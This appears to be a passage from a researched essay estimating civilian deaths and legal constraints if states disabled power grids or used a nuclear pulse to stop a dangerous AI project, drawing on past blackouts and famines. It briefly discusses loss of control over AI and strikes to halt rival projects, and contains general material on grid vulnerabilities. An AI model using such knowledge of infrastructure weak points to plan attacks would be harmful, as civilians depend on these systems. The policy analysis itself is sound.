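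When the oxygen or the battery runs low, many of these people go to hospital at about the same time. This happened in Spain in 2025, and some hospitals set aside special areas for them. At least one person there died because a home ventilator stopped. The same rush to hospital had happened in New York in 2003. Prezant, Clair and colleagues, in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, linked a rise in emergency calls and hospital visits to the failure of breathing equipment.

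Dialysis patients can go somewhat longer without power. Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, usually in three sessions a week. Missing one session is dangerous, and missing several can be fatal. Each session also needs more than a hundred litres of purified water, so a clinic with a generator may still have to close if it loses its water supply. In Texas, the official death count includes 25 people whose existing illnesses worsened, for example because the blackout interrupted their dialysis or oxygen, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

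### Cold, heat and carbon monoxide

Cold caused 161 of the 246 deaths in the Texas count, and at least 125 of those victims were 60 or older. A gas boiler generally needs electricity for its controls and pump, so people can lose their heating even while the gas still flows. Many then use generators, barbecues or camping stoves, which produce carbon monoxide, an odourless gas that can kill people in their sleep. It killed 19 people in the Texas count, and hospitals and clinics treated more than 1,400 others for poisoning. Fires killed another ten. In the Iberian blackout, carbon monoxide and fire together caused four of the eight deaths that officials confirmed in the two countries.

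Heat can be just as deadly to frail people when air conditioning stops. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, 12 residents of a Florida nursing home died when it lost its cooling, although a working hospital was across the street. Across Florida's nursing homes, residents whose homes lost power were about 25% more likely to die within a week and about 10% more likely to die within a month, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*.

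### Water

Blackouts can cut off water because electric pumps move it through the mains and up tall buildings. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes how pumps failed in buildings of more than six floors during the 2003 New York blackout. In Texas, pipes also froze and burst. About 590 public water systems failed there, and 12 million people were told to boil their water when many of them had no electricity to do it with. Some hospitals also lost water.

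A study of Texas nursing homes suggests that losing both power and water is much worse than losing only one. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 homes, of which 231 had reported losing power or water. Weekly death rates fell after the storm in homes with and without outages, mainly because residents had begun to receive COVID-19 vaccines, but they fell by 0.13 percentage points less in the homes with outages. This is a large difference, since fewer than 0.6% of residents died in a typical week. It implies about 40 additional deaths over the four weeks studied.

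In homes that lost both power and water, the difference was 0.60 points, with a wide interval from 0.04 to 1.16. There was no significant difference for homes that lost only one of the two. A power cut alone may still be harmful, because the analysis left out the week of the storm and the week after it, when failed equipment and cold rooms would have killed people fastest. The Florida study included the first days and found its largest effect then.

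### Telephones, internet and emergency calls

Communications networks in Spain and Portugal failed gradually because batteries kept them running for a while after the mains failed. According to Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic, traffic in Portugal halved almost at once and was about 90% below the previous week's level within five hours. In Spain, it was down about 60% at first and about 80% later. Much of the first drop came from home routers and office computers that had no battery.

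Mobile masts without generators worked only until their batteries ran out. As masts failed, more people had to share the ones that still worked. A phone can call 112, the European emergency number, through any company's mast within range, but Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that in some areas even these calls did not connect. Landlines were little help because fibre-optic connections need electricity in the customer's home, unlike the old copper lines, which carried power from the telephone exchange. The authorities sent no mass text alerts, and patchy coverage would have kept many people from receiving them.

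Ambulance crews normally used mobile phones or a digital radio network. Some had older analogue radios that would have worked without these networks, but staff often did not know how to use them. Managers also had trouble reaching off-duty staff, and ambulances had trouble reaching hospitals.

Ambulance service figures from the Asturias region suggest that total calls fell slightly during the blackout. The researchers think this may have been because people could not get through. Officials watching only the number of calls could have concluded that the blackout was doing little harm.

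### Iraq in 1991

The American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power stations in January and February 1991. By the end of the war, the country was generating about 4% of its pre-war electricity. Pumps and sewage works stopped, and many people drank from polluted rivers. Diarrhoea, typhoid and cholera spread as the weather warmed.

The best-known measurement of the effect on children is *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq*, which Alberto Ascherio and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1992. Interviewers visited 271 clusters of households in late summer 1991 and recorded the histories of 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died. After the war began, children under five died at 3.2 times the previous rate (confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7). The researchers estimated that more than 46,900 additional children died between January and August 1991.

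The researchers attributed these deaths to the war and the trade sanctions together, and much of the increase probably had little to do with electricity. Child mortality rose by about 70% in Baghdad, which had depended heavily on the damaged grid, but more than fivefold in the north, where Kurds had fled into the mountains that spring after the government crushed their uprising. The sanctions also restricted imports, so engineers had trouble getting parts for pumps and power stations.

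Estimates of all deaths from the war vary widely, according to *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths*. In one of the most detailed, the American demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated in 1993 that the war had directly killed about 3,500 civilians, and that disease and other postwar health effects had killed about 111,000 people. If she was roughly right, counting only the civilians killed by bombs would have missed most of the deaths.

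Iraqi figures for the following years are much less trustworthy. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate that the war and sanctions killed between 380,000 and 480,000 young children from 1991 to 1998, and another of no more than 68,000 up to 1996. The higher estimate relied on a 1999 survey by UNICEF and Saddam Hussein's government. Surveys after his fall did not find the enormous rise in child mortality that the 1999 survey had shown, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that his government had manipulated the 1999 data.

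The 1992 study used its own interviews, so this finding does not refute it. The later surveys are also a poor check on it, because they usually average child mortality over several years, which can hide a sharp rise that lasted eight months. Many Iraqi children probably died in 1991 because of dirty water, but nobody can say how many would have lived if the coalition had spared the power stations.

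### Ukraine since 2022

Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022 and resumed them repeatedly over more than three years. In November 2022, Hans Kluge, the World Health Organization's director for Europe, said that hundreds of hospitals and clinics could no longer work fully because they lacked fuel, water or electricity. Surgeons at Kyiv's Heart Institute finished an operation on a child by headlamp after missiles cut the power.

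*Attacks on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure*, a report by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, examined nine waves of attacks between March and August 2024 and described how power loss disrupted water supply, sewage, heating and medical care. Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity in that spring's attacks, roughly half its peak demand the previous winter. After another large attack in January 2026, Kyiv's mayor said about 6,000 apartment buildings, half the city's total, had no heating in temperatures well below freezing.

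Ukraine has nevertheless kept most of its hospitals running. Engineers repaired damaged equipment between attacks, neighbouring countries sold it electricity, and donors sent generators and transformers. Grid companies published timetables of planned cuts, so families could charge batteries and fill the bath before the power went off. None of this would help much in the first hours of an unexpected blackout.

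The number of people who died because of these blackouts is unknown. The UN mission verified 2,514 civilians killed in Ukraine in 2025, but that figure covers victims of weapons and excludes deaths such as that of a pensioner whose heart fails in an unheated flat. Excess deaths would be hard to estimate because millions of people have left the country or moved within it, Ukraine cannot register deaths normally in occupied areas, and the war raises mortality in many other ways.

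### Which cases resemble an attack on a data centre's power

An attack on a single power station would usually be manageable even if the station fed the public grid, because operators keep enough spare capacity to cover the sudden failure of their largest unit. If the attack also disabled a data centre drawing a gigawatt, the grid would have a gigawatt less demand to meet. The shortfall in Texas in 2021 was far larger. At the worst point, the operator had to disconnect about 20 gigawatts of demand, as much as 20 large power stations produce.

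Texas is the closest peacetime comparison for an attack that destroyed many power stations at once. The grid still worked there, but it had too little electricity for several days, and people died mainly because of the weather. An attack that made the whole grid collapse without much physical damage would be more like New York in 2003 or Spain in 2025. Ukraine is a better guide to a long campaign of repeated attacks to stop a rival from rebuilding its AI project. Iraq is a much worse case than most proposals envisage, since the coalition disabled nearly all of the country's generation while sanctions made repairs difficult.

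A nuclear pulse over a continent would differ from these blackouts because there might be little undamaged territory nearby from which help could come. Spain used electricity from France and Morocco to restart its grid, and NYU Langone's patients went to hospitals a few miles away. Puerto Rico received fuel and repair crews from the mainland, and more than a quarter of a million people left the island within five months. Unlike a blackout, the pulse might also damage the telephones, pumps and generator controls that people rely on when mains power fails.

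Multiplying a past death rate by the population of a continent would therefore be misleading. Applying Puerto Rico's rate to about 340 million Americans gives roughly 300,000 deaths. That figure would be far too high if EPRI is right that power would return about as quickly as after past large blackouts, and probably much too low if the power stayed off for many months without outside help.

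## Food, water and survival in a blackout lasting months

If a nuclear pulse blacked out most of a continent, people would have to live mainly on existing supplies and what they could still grow, pump and transport. The number of deaths would depend above all on how long the power stayed off. Lowell Wood, a physicist on the EMP Commission, told senators that power might return in hours or in decades, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005).

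### Replacing large power transformers

The longest outages would come from damage to large power transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Weiss and Weiss found in their 2019 review, *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, that a single transformer can cost more than $10 million, so companies can't afford to keep many spares.

The average wait for a new transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power Magazine reported that in the second quarter of 2025 the same consultancy found waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the step-up transformers that connect power stations to the grid. That September, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) noted some improvement, but waits were still two to three years. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives 36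 to 48 months for some specialised units, and ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports up to four years for high-capacity ones. Data-centre developers compete for the same factory slots, so the growth of AI has probably made the grid harder to repair.

Much of this wait is time in a queue. After a disaster, factories could send the stricken country transformers that other customers had ordered, if the designs were close enough and those customers' governments agreed. But factories cannot quickly produce hundreds more. If they could divert ten a month, an invented figure, replacing 14 transformers, the most that EPRI thought a pulse would put at risk, would take six weeks. Replacing 300, roughly the number that one consultant thought an extreme solar storm could damage or destroy, would take two and a half years.

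Spare transformers help only if they fit and can reach the site. Power companies share some of their spares. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners drove three specially designed transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. Ordinary transformers take much longer to move. At the 2005 hearing, Senator Jon Kyl recalled a fire in Phoenix that burned two transformers. The replacements took a long time to arrive and needed a special truck, and the city barely had enough capacity left in the meantime.

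### Restarting a dead grid

Restarting a grid that has completely collapsed, which engineers call a black start, is hard even if nothing is damaged. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Some hydroelectric dams and gas turbines can start without the grid, using batteries or a diesel generator. Operators send power from one of these to a larger station, then connect customers in small blocks, because a sudden mismatch between supply and demand would shut everything down again. They do this in several places at once, then join the restored areas together.

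After the blackout of August 2003, the affected part of the United States had power again within two days. William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission, told a hearing in July 2008 that this was because the grid's protective controls had worked, so nothing was damaged (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). He said a pulse might break those controls, which could expose transformers and switches to damage. He also warned that operators who did not know what had happened might do more harm than the pulse while trying to restart the system. He wanted the government to protect the parts that take longest to replace, so that power could return before people ran out of what they needed to live.

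At a 2005 hearing, Wood complained that the United States had no plan for a black start after a continent-wide collapse. American operators must now keep and rehearse regional plans, but nobody has had to carry one out across a continent with many controls broken. Crews restarting the grid would also need telephones. Peter Fonash, the official responsible for emergency communications, told the same hearing that tests of the main telephone switches had led his agency to expect serious disruption but rapid recovery. He added that newer networks would need new tests, and most calls now travel over them.

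### Food in shops, warehouses and grain stores

Food would begin to spoil on the first day. A closed refrigerator keeps it safe for about four hours, and a full freezer for about two days. Shops could not take cards, and lorries could deliver only until they ran out of fuel.

The EMP Commission's long report of 2008 estimated that supermarkets hold enough food for one to three days, but that regional warehouses usually hold about a month's supply for several counties. The figure of about three days' food for a typical city, which Graham agreed to the same year, covers only the shops. The report also noted that people are virtually incapacitated after two weeks without food and usually die after one or two months.

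Grain stores hold much more food. An adult can survive for months on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, or roughly 2,100 kilocalories. At that rate, 340 million Americans would need about 75 million tonnes a year. The country harvests roughly 400 million tonnes of maize alone each year, most of it for animals, fuel and export. Even just before the maize harvest, when stocks are low, the stored maize and wheat would usually provide enough calories for bare survival for about a year. The diet would be miserable and lack some nutrients. Flour mills would be idle, but people can boil whole wheat or crack maize by hand if they have clean water and something to burn.

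Most of this grain is far from the cities. A day's ration for the whole country would weigh 204,000 tonnes, or about 8,200 lorry loads of 25 tonnes each. If each lorry burned 600 litres of diesel on a 1,600-kilometre round trip, these essential deliveries would need about five million litres a day, less than 1% of the 600 million or so that Americans normally use. But somebody would have to find that fuel, get it out of the tanks, decide who received it, and tell millions of people without telephones where to collect their food.

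Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst on the commission's staff, doubted that society would stay orderly enough for this. He told the senators that after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, people in eight counties had no food or water and could not find out where to get any, and the National Guard had to restore order. Help then arrived from the rest of the country, which would be much less likely in a continental blackout. Andrew is a reasonable warning about the first week, but we can learn little from it about what people would do in the third month, after they had had time to organise.

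The next harvest would also be at risk. Without electricity, most irrigation pumps would stop, and without diesel, farmers could not plant or reap at anything near today's scale. Factories that make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas need steady power, so a farmer with enough fertiliser for this year might have none for the next. Wood expected Americans to miss the harvest and starve the following winter. That is plausible if the power failed in spring and stayed off until autumn, and nobody reserved fuel for farms. If the power failed in November, that year's grain would already be in store.

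### Water and sewage

Thirst kills much faster than hunger. The commission's 2008 report estimated that people can die after three to four days without water, and that shops stock enough drinks for one to three days. Taps on the lower floors in New York might keep running, because mountain reservoirs supply most of the city by gravity. A city that pumps its water from wells or a river would have only what was in its tanks, often about a day's supply. Many waterworks have generators, but these need diesel, and the works also need regular deliveries of chlorine.

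Sewage is a slower danger. It flows downhill to pumping stations that lift it towards the treatment works. When the pumps stop, it backs up into streets and low-lying homes or spills into rivers that may supply drinking water to the next town downstream. The commission expected thirsty people to drink from lakes and streams just as these became more polluted. Iraq's epidemics in 1991 began in much the same way.

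Lorries could not carry enough water to replace the mains. At three litres each, 340 million people drink about a million tonnes a day, five times the weight of their grain ration, and they need several times more for washing and cooking. People would therefore have to make local water safe. Boiling works but uses fuel, and many gas stoves will not light without electricity. A litre of household bleach can disinfect several thousand litres of clear water, though it does not kill every parasite or remove chemicals. Bleach, printed instructions and fuel for the pumps might save more lives in the first month than extra food.

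### Farming without industry

In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much crop yields would fall if the whole world lost its electrical infrastructure. They fitted a statistical model to the yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat in places that use different amounts of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, then used it to predict yields without these inputs. Depending on the crop, yields would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, when farmers could still ration their stocks, and by 35% to 48% once the stocks had gone. Parts of Europe and the Americas would lose as much as 75% of their yields, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

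These estimates cover only crops in the field, so they leave out people who might starve because food could not reach them. They may also be too optimistic about rich countries, because the evidence on farming without tractors comes from places where people have hand tools, working animals and experience of using them. Very few farmers in Iowa have all three.

A smaller harvest could still feed many people. In *Redefining agricultural yields* (2013), Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated that 36% of the calories in the world's crops go to animals and another 9% to biofuels and other industrial uses. Together that is about as much as Moersdorf and colleagues expect the world to lose. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (2016), Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues proposed giving these crops to people, wasting less food and farming more land. People would have to eat grain that now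 feeds pigs and cattle, and governments would have to arrange this within weeks, so nobody can say how many deaths the plan would prevent.

Other remedies for food shortages would also fail without power. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a disaster in which farming stops but the rest of the economy is undamaged. It finds the United States relatively well placed, because its large food stocks give it time to increase production of alternative foods. In a long blackout, the country would have the same stocks but could not count on factories to make the alternatives.

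North Korea's famine in the 1990s offers some evidence. The country had lost most of its subsidised Soviet fuel, and the fertiliser plants and irrigation pumps that its farms relied on heavily often stood idle. Floods made matters worse. The demographers Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimated in 2001 that the famine killed between 600,000 and a million people, or about 3% to 5% of the population. A total blackout would probably be worse, because North Korea received foreign food aid and kept some electricity. But its government was unusually bad at feeding people, and it had no grain surplus like America's.

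### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The most famous estimate, that a year without power would kill up to nine in ten Americans, grew out of a comparison with the past. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to U.S. Military and Civilian Infrastructure* (1999), Congressman Curt Weldon mentioned the idea that a pulse could return the United States to the 19th century, though he noted that others expected much more manageable effects. Wood told the same hearing about government studies from the 1970s of recovery after a nuclear war, in which the country remained at the technology of the early 20th century until electrical equipment began to arrive from abroad.

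In July 2004 Congressman Roscoe Bartlett recalled asking Wood how such old technology could support the present population. Wood had answered that the population would shrink until the technology could support it. Bartlett guessed that two-thirds might die. Wood replied that the country's population had been almost ten times smaller in the late 19th century, and that the country no longer had the horses and mules that pulled farm machinery then. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019) reproduces the exchange.

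The 90% figure seems to have first appeared in Wood's March 2005 testimony, as the worst end of a range that began with an ordinary blackout and essentially no deaths. Later in the hearing, he said the commission had estimated tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for over a year, and added that most Americans would die. Tens of millions would have been a minority of the population, so his statements covered very different outcomes.

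William Forstchen's novel *One Second After* then made the number famous. At the July 2008 hearing, Bartlett described an unpublished copy, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after a pulse, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range", although nobody had experience of such a loss. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

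The only calculation shown is therefore a subtraction, and its result depends on the choice of year. The table assumes a present population of 330 million.

| Year taken as the model | US population then | Share of today's population above that number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1860 | 31 million | 91% |
| 1882 | 50 million | 85% |
| 1922 | 110 million | 67% |

Wood's "almost ten times" does not fit the late 19th century. By 1860 the US population had already passed 29 million, about a tenth of its 2004 level, and by 1890 it was 63 million. More importantly, the 1860 population is not a measure of how many people the land could feed, because the country exported food, was still settling new farmland, and grew crops that yielded far less than modern varieties. But the comparison could also be too optimistic, because Americans in 1860 had the animals, tools and skills for that way of life, which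 most Americans now lack.

Later speakers made the number sound firmer. Pry (2014) testified that a pulse or a solar superstorm could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. In 2015 testimony, copied by the blog Energy Skeptic, he attributed this estimate to the EMP Commission. According to Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that there were two estimates of the share killed, two-thirds and 90%, and that the 2008 report dealt with them briefly.

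Weiss and Weiss found no published model behind the claim and could not validate a primary source for it, although they take the danger to the grid seriously and criticise the power industry for neglecting it. The transcripts of 2005 and 2008 do give a source for the number, but no model. The Space Review points out that a one-kiloton device would produce a much weaker E3, the phase that threatens transformers, which makes a year-long national blackout less likely. But a nuclear power that used a pulse against an AI would have much larger weapons available.

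Graham, Woolsey and Pry defended the 90% estimate in 2019 as a worst case, quoting the old testimony and repeating the comparison with 1882. The commission was more careful in its 2017 reports, warning of the death of "a large fraction" of Americans in a long blackout. Forstchen still expects a majority to die within a year, according to Townhall (2025). A majority could die if the power stayed off for a year, little food moved and no help came. Nobody has shown that a pulse would cause all of this, and the reasoning behind the estimate is far too rough to support a figure as precise as 90%.

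### How the length of the outage changes the result

A simple model with invented inputs shows why estimates differ so much. Let *S* be the number of months for which stored food that can actually reach people would feed everyone. Let *a* be the share of people whom new food can feed during the blackout, and *L* the length of the blackout in months. If everyone shares, the stocks last *S*/(1 − *a*) months. After that, a share 1 − *a* of the population has nothing to eat. Assume that these people all survive for one month and die at a steady rate during the next. The share of the population that starves is then

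(1 − *a*) × (*L* − *S*/(1 − *a*) − 1),

where the second bracket counts as 0 if it is negative and as 1 if it is greater than 1.

| Illustrative stocks and new supply | 3-month blackout | 6-month blackout | 12-month blackout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month of stocks, new food for 30% | 40% die | 70% die | 70% die |
| 3 months of stocks, new food for 30% | None | 50% die | 70% die |
| 6 months of stocks, new food for 30% | None | None | 70% die |
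| 9 months of stocks, new food for 30% | None | None | None |
| 3 months of stocks, new food for 60% | None | None | 40% die |

With three months of food stocks and new food for 30% of people, nobody starves if the power returns after five months, but 70% of people have died if it returns after six and a half. Nobody can forecast the length of a continental blackout that accurately. Deaths reach 90% only if the stocks run out and new food feeds just one person in ten, as Graham assumed when he spoke of 30 million survivors.

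Deaths would be more gradual than the model predicts, because some city districts would run out of food in the second week while towns beside grain stores could have enough for years. The model also leaves out deaths from dirty water, cold and violence, which would occur even where there was enough food.

In this example, doubling food stocks from three months to six saves nobody in a year-long blackout, because everyone without new food still dies before the power returns. Doubling the new supply from 30% to 60% saves 30% of the population. Getting power and fuel to some railways, farms and waterworks could therefore matter more than a larger reserve, even if most homes remained without power.

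## International law and the agreement that states would need

A government that wanted to bomb a foreign data centre would have to consider two bodies of law. One governs whether a state may use force. The other, the law of armed conflict, limits how states fight and applies to both the aggressor and the victim. A strike on a legitimate military target can therefore be illegal because the attacker had no right to use force, and a state lawfully defending itself can still commit war crimes.

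### Whether a state may attack at all

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which discusses sabotage of Chinese data in a race for AI, lists three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack.

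The ban on threats of force is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be illegal, a declared readiness to use it is illegal too. Covert sabotage that breaks nothing physical may not count as "force", though it can still violate the other state's sovereignty.

Supporters of strikes usually rely on self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, describes a school of lawyers who take those words to mean that a state must suffer an attack before it may respond. Many others would let a state act against an imminent attack. They often cite the Caroline, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US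 secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to leave "no moment for deliberation".

A half-finished training run fits neither version of self-defence well. It is not an armed attack, and it usually leaves weeks or months for deliberation. An attacker could argue that the last chance to stop a superintelligence may come long before it harms anyone. In 2002 the United States made a similar argument about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and many governments rejected it. The argument is weaker still if the danger is an accident, because a government whose companies lose control of an AI has not attacked anybody. International law excuses some illegal acts that a state commits to escape a grave and imminent peril, but not acts of aggression.

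The UN Security Council can authorise force against any "threat to the peace", and it could decide that an AI project is such a threat before the project has harmed anyone. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, which makes them the most likely targets, and each can veto any resolution against itself.

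The UN Security Council has ruled on the 1981 Osirak strike, which Yudkowsky cites as a precedent. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and found Iraq entitled to redress. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and accepted inspections, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. Osirak therefore shows that a state can carry out such a strike without being sanctioned, but the legal ruling goes against Yudkowsky. The Council did not condemn Israel's 2007 strike on Syria or the American strikes on Iran in 2025. This is weak evidence that those attacks were legal, especially the American ones, since the United States could have vetoed any criticism.

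### Why a treaty cannot license an attack on an outsider

A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified this much older rule. If the United States and China agreed to ban large training runs, a country that stayed out would not breach their treaty by starting one. The two governments also could not give each other permission to bomb that country. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' obligations under the Charter override their other agreements, and a treaty that purported to allow aggression would probably be void.

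States that join a treaty can consent in advance to some intervention on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. An AI treaty could let inspectors seize chips or cut off a member's data centre. Lawyers disagree about whether this consent remains valid if the state's current government objects, and states outside the treaty have not consented at all.

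A coalition could bind states outside it through the UN Security Council. In 2004 the Council required every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, without requiring each to sign a treaty. It could impose a limit on training runs in the same way and authorise force against a state that broke the limit. The coalition would then need Russia, Britain and France, as well as the United States and China, not to use their vetoes.

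### When a data centre is a lawful target

In wartime, attackers may aim only at military objectives. An object usually counts as one if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the most detailed legal analysis of the drone strikes in the Gulf, starts from this definition. A data centre that helps an army choose targets meets it, but one that only stores the personnel files of park rangers does not, even if the rangers work for the army.

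Legal opinions on the Gulf strikes differ mainly in their confidence. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very probably purely civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) more cautiously says that military use could make a commercial data centre a target, but that the public record does not show the strikes were lawful. The Intercept (2026) reported scholars' view that the armed forces' growing use of the cloud is making it a target.

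The law judges an attacker by what it knew beforehand, and the prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat a site as civilian. Iran said it struck the data centres to find out what they did for its enemies, but Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish this before it strikes. If that was the real aim, the strikes were probably illegal even if the buildings later turn out to have held military data.

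The legal definition of a military objective depends on contribution to military action, not on danger, so a site that only trains AI may not meet it. A company that might lose control of its model could endanger everyone on Earth without contributing to any army's operations, and its data centre would then be a civilian object. The site could qualify by its purpose if the armed forces planned to use the model, but Just Security's analysts would require such use to be almost certain. They also think that having trained a military model in the past is not enough. A government that took over its AI industry for defence would therefore make its data centres easier to attack lawfully.

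Even a military objective may not be attacked if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Just Security notes that destroying one of several centres that hold the same military data brings little advantage, because the army can recover the data from the others. The same applies to model weights and computing power. Destroying the largest AI site of March 2026 would have undone only about two weeks of growth in the world's computing power, which can justify very little civilian harm. An attacker would argue that it was saving humanity, but no court has decided whether preventing a possible catastrophe counts as a military advantage.

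### Shared cloud sites and power stations

When an army uses part of a commercial data centre, the whole building becomes a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that damage to civilian servers in the same building does not count in the proportionality assessment, at least if the attacker cannot hit the military servers separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks it does count. If an army used 5% of a building's servers, an American commander could disregard the loss of the other 95%, while a commander who followed the ICRC would have to weigh it.

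Both views require the attacker to consider foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building. If the loss of a cloud site would cut off critical medical services, the attacker must take the harm to patients into account. It need not consider inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working, unless this leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. The research on ransomware makes it hard to argue that deaths in hospitals were unforeseeable. But an attacker may not know which hospitals depend on a particular building. RUSI points out that cloud providers do not publish this and can move a customer's work from one region to another. Because of such moves, a target list could be out of date by the time of the attack.

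Operators can move computing work across borders. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that computers supporting one country's army may be in several neutral states, and that attacking them there would widen the war.

Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. In the ICRC's view, a state that could block an army's access to a data centre by hacking should do that instead of bombing servers that civilians also use. The defender also has a duty, where feasible, to keep military computing away from civilian data, especially health and banking records. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns technology companies that their risks in conflict zones now range from being targeted to being held legally liable.

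Power stations have often been treated as military objectives because armies, railways and arms factories need electricity. In 2005 an international commission found that Ethiopia had lawfully bombed a nearly finished Eritrean power station during the war between the two countries. The law has not become more permissive since then. In 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over attacks on Ukraine's grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that, even where a target might have been military, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

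Attacking a power station that serves only a civilian data centre would be as hard to justify as attacking the data centre itself. If the station also supplies a city, the attacker must take into account the foreseeable deaths from failed ventilators, cold homes and dirty water. Blackouts in Iraq, Texas and Ukraine have shown these dangers, so attackers would find it much harder to claim they did not know about them. Nuclear power stations, from which some AI companies now buy electricity, have additional protection under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions if an attack could release dangerous radiation. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined that protocol, though they accept many of its other rules as customary law.

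The protocol also forbids attacks on objects indispensable to civilian survival, such as crops, food stores and drinking-water works, when the specific purpose is to deny people food or water. An attacker who cut off a region's power to stop an AI would have a different purpose, so this rule might not apply even if the water supply failed. Some lawyers would extend the rule to electricity where water supplies depend on it. Either way, foreseeable illness or death from the loss of water would count in the proportionality assessment.

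### Treaties that apply to a nuclear pulse

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to carry out any nuclear test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space or under water, even above their own territory. When the US Senate debated the treaty, President Kennedy assured senators that it would not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons to defend the country. The treaty therefore applies most clearly to explosions outside any war, which might include a pulse against a rogue AI. A member must give three months' notice before withdrawing.

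The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. It does not clearly prevent a state from setting off a pulse with a missile that rises into space and comes down without entering orbit. But it does require a state to consult others before any activity that could seriously interfere with those states' use of space, which surely includes an explosion that would ruin satellites for months.

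| Treaty | What it forbids | Nuclear-armed states that have not joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water, though the United States excludes wartime use | China, France, North Korea |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or stationed in space | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any use of nuclear weapons | All nine |

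The law of armed conflict applies whatever treaties a state has signed. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit to military objectives. A continental pulse would reach every hospital and waterworks below it, so it is hard to see how it could comply. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate this law, but the judges could not decide whether it would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A government that feared a rogue AI would rely on this unresolved point, although the judges were thinking of war between states.

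### How other nuclear powers would see the launch

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, but they cannot identify the warhead or the reason for firing it. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine can take much less, so a president may have only a few minutes to decide whether an attack is under way. Military planners have long feared that a nuclear war would open with a high-altitude explosion to disrupt radar and communications. An explosion meant to disable an AI would look the same, and the 150 explosions in Vermeer's extreme example would look like a full attack.

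In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be an American missile from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's officers opened the case from which he could authorise a nuclear response. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A single unarmed rocket caused this alarm, at a time when relations with Russia were fairly good.

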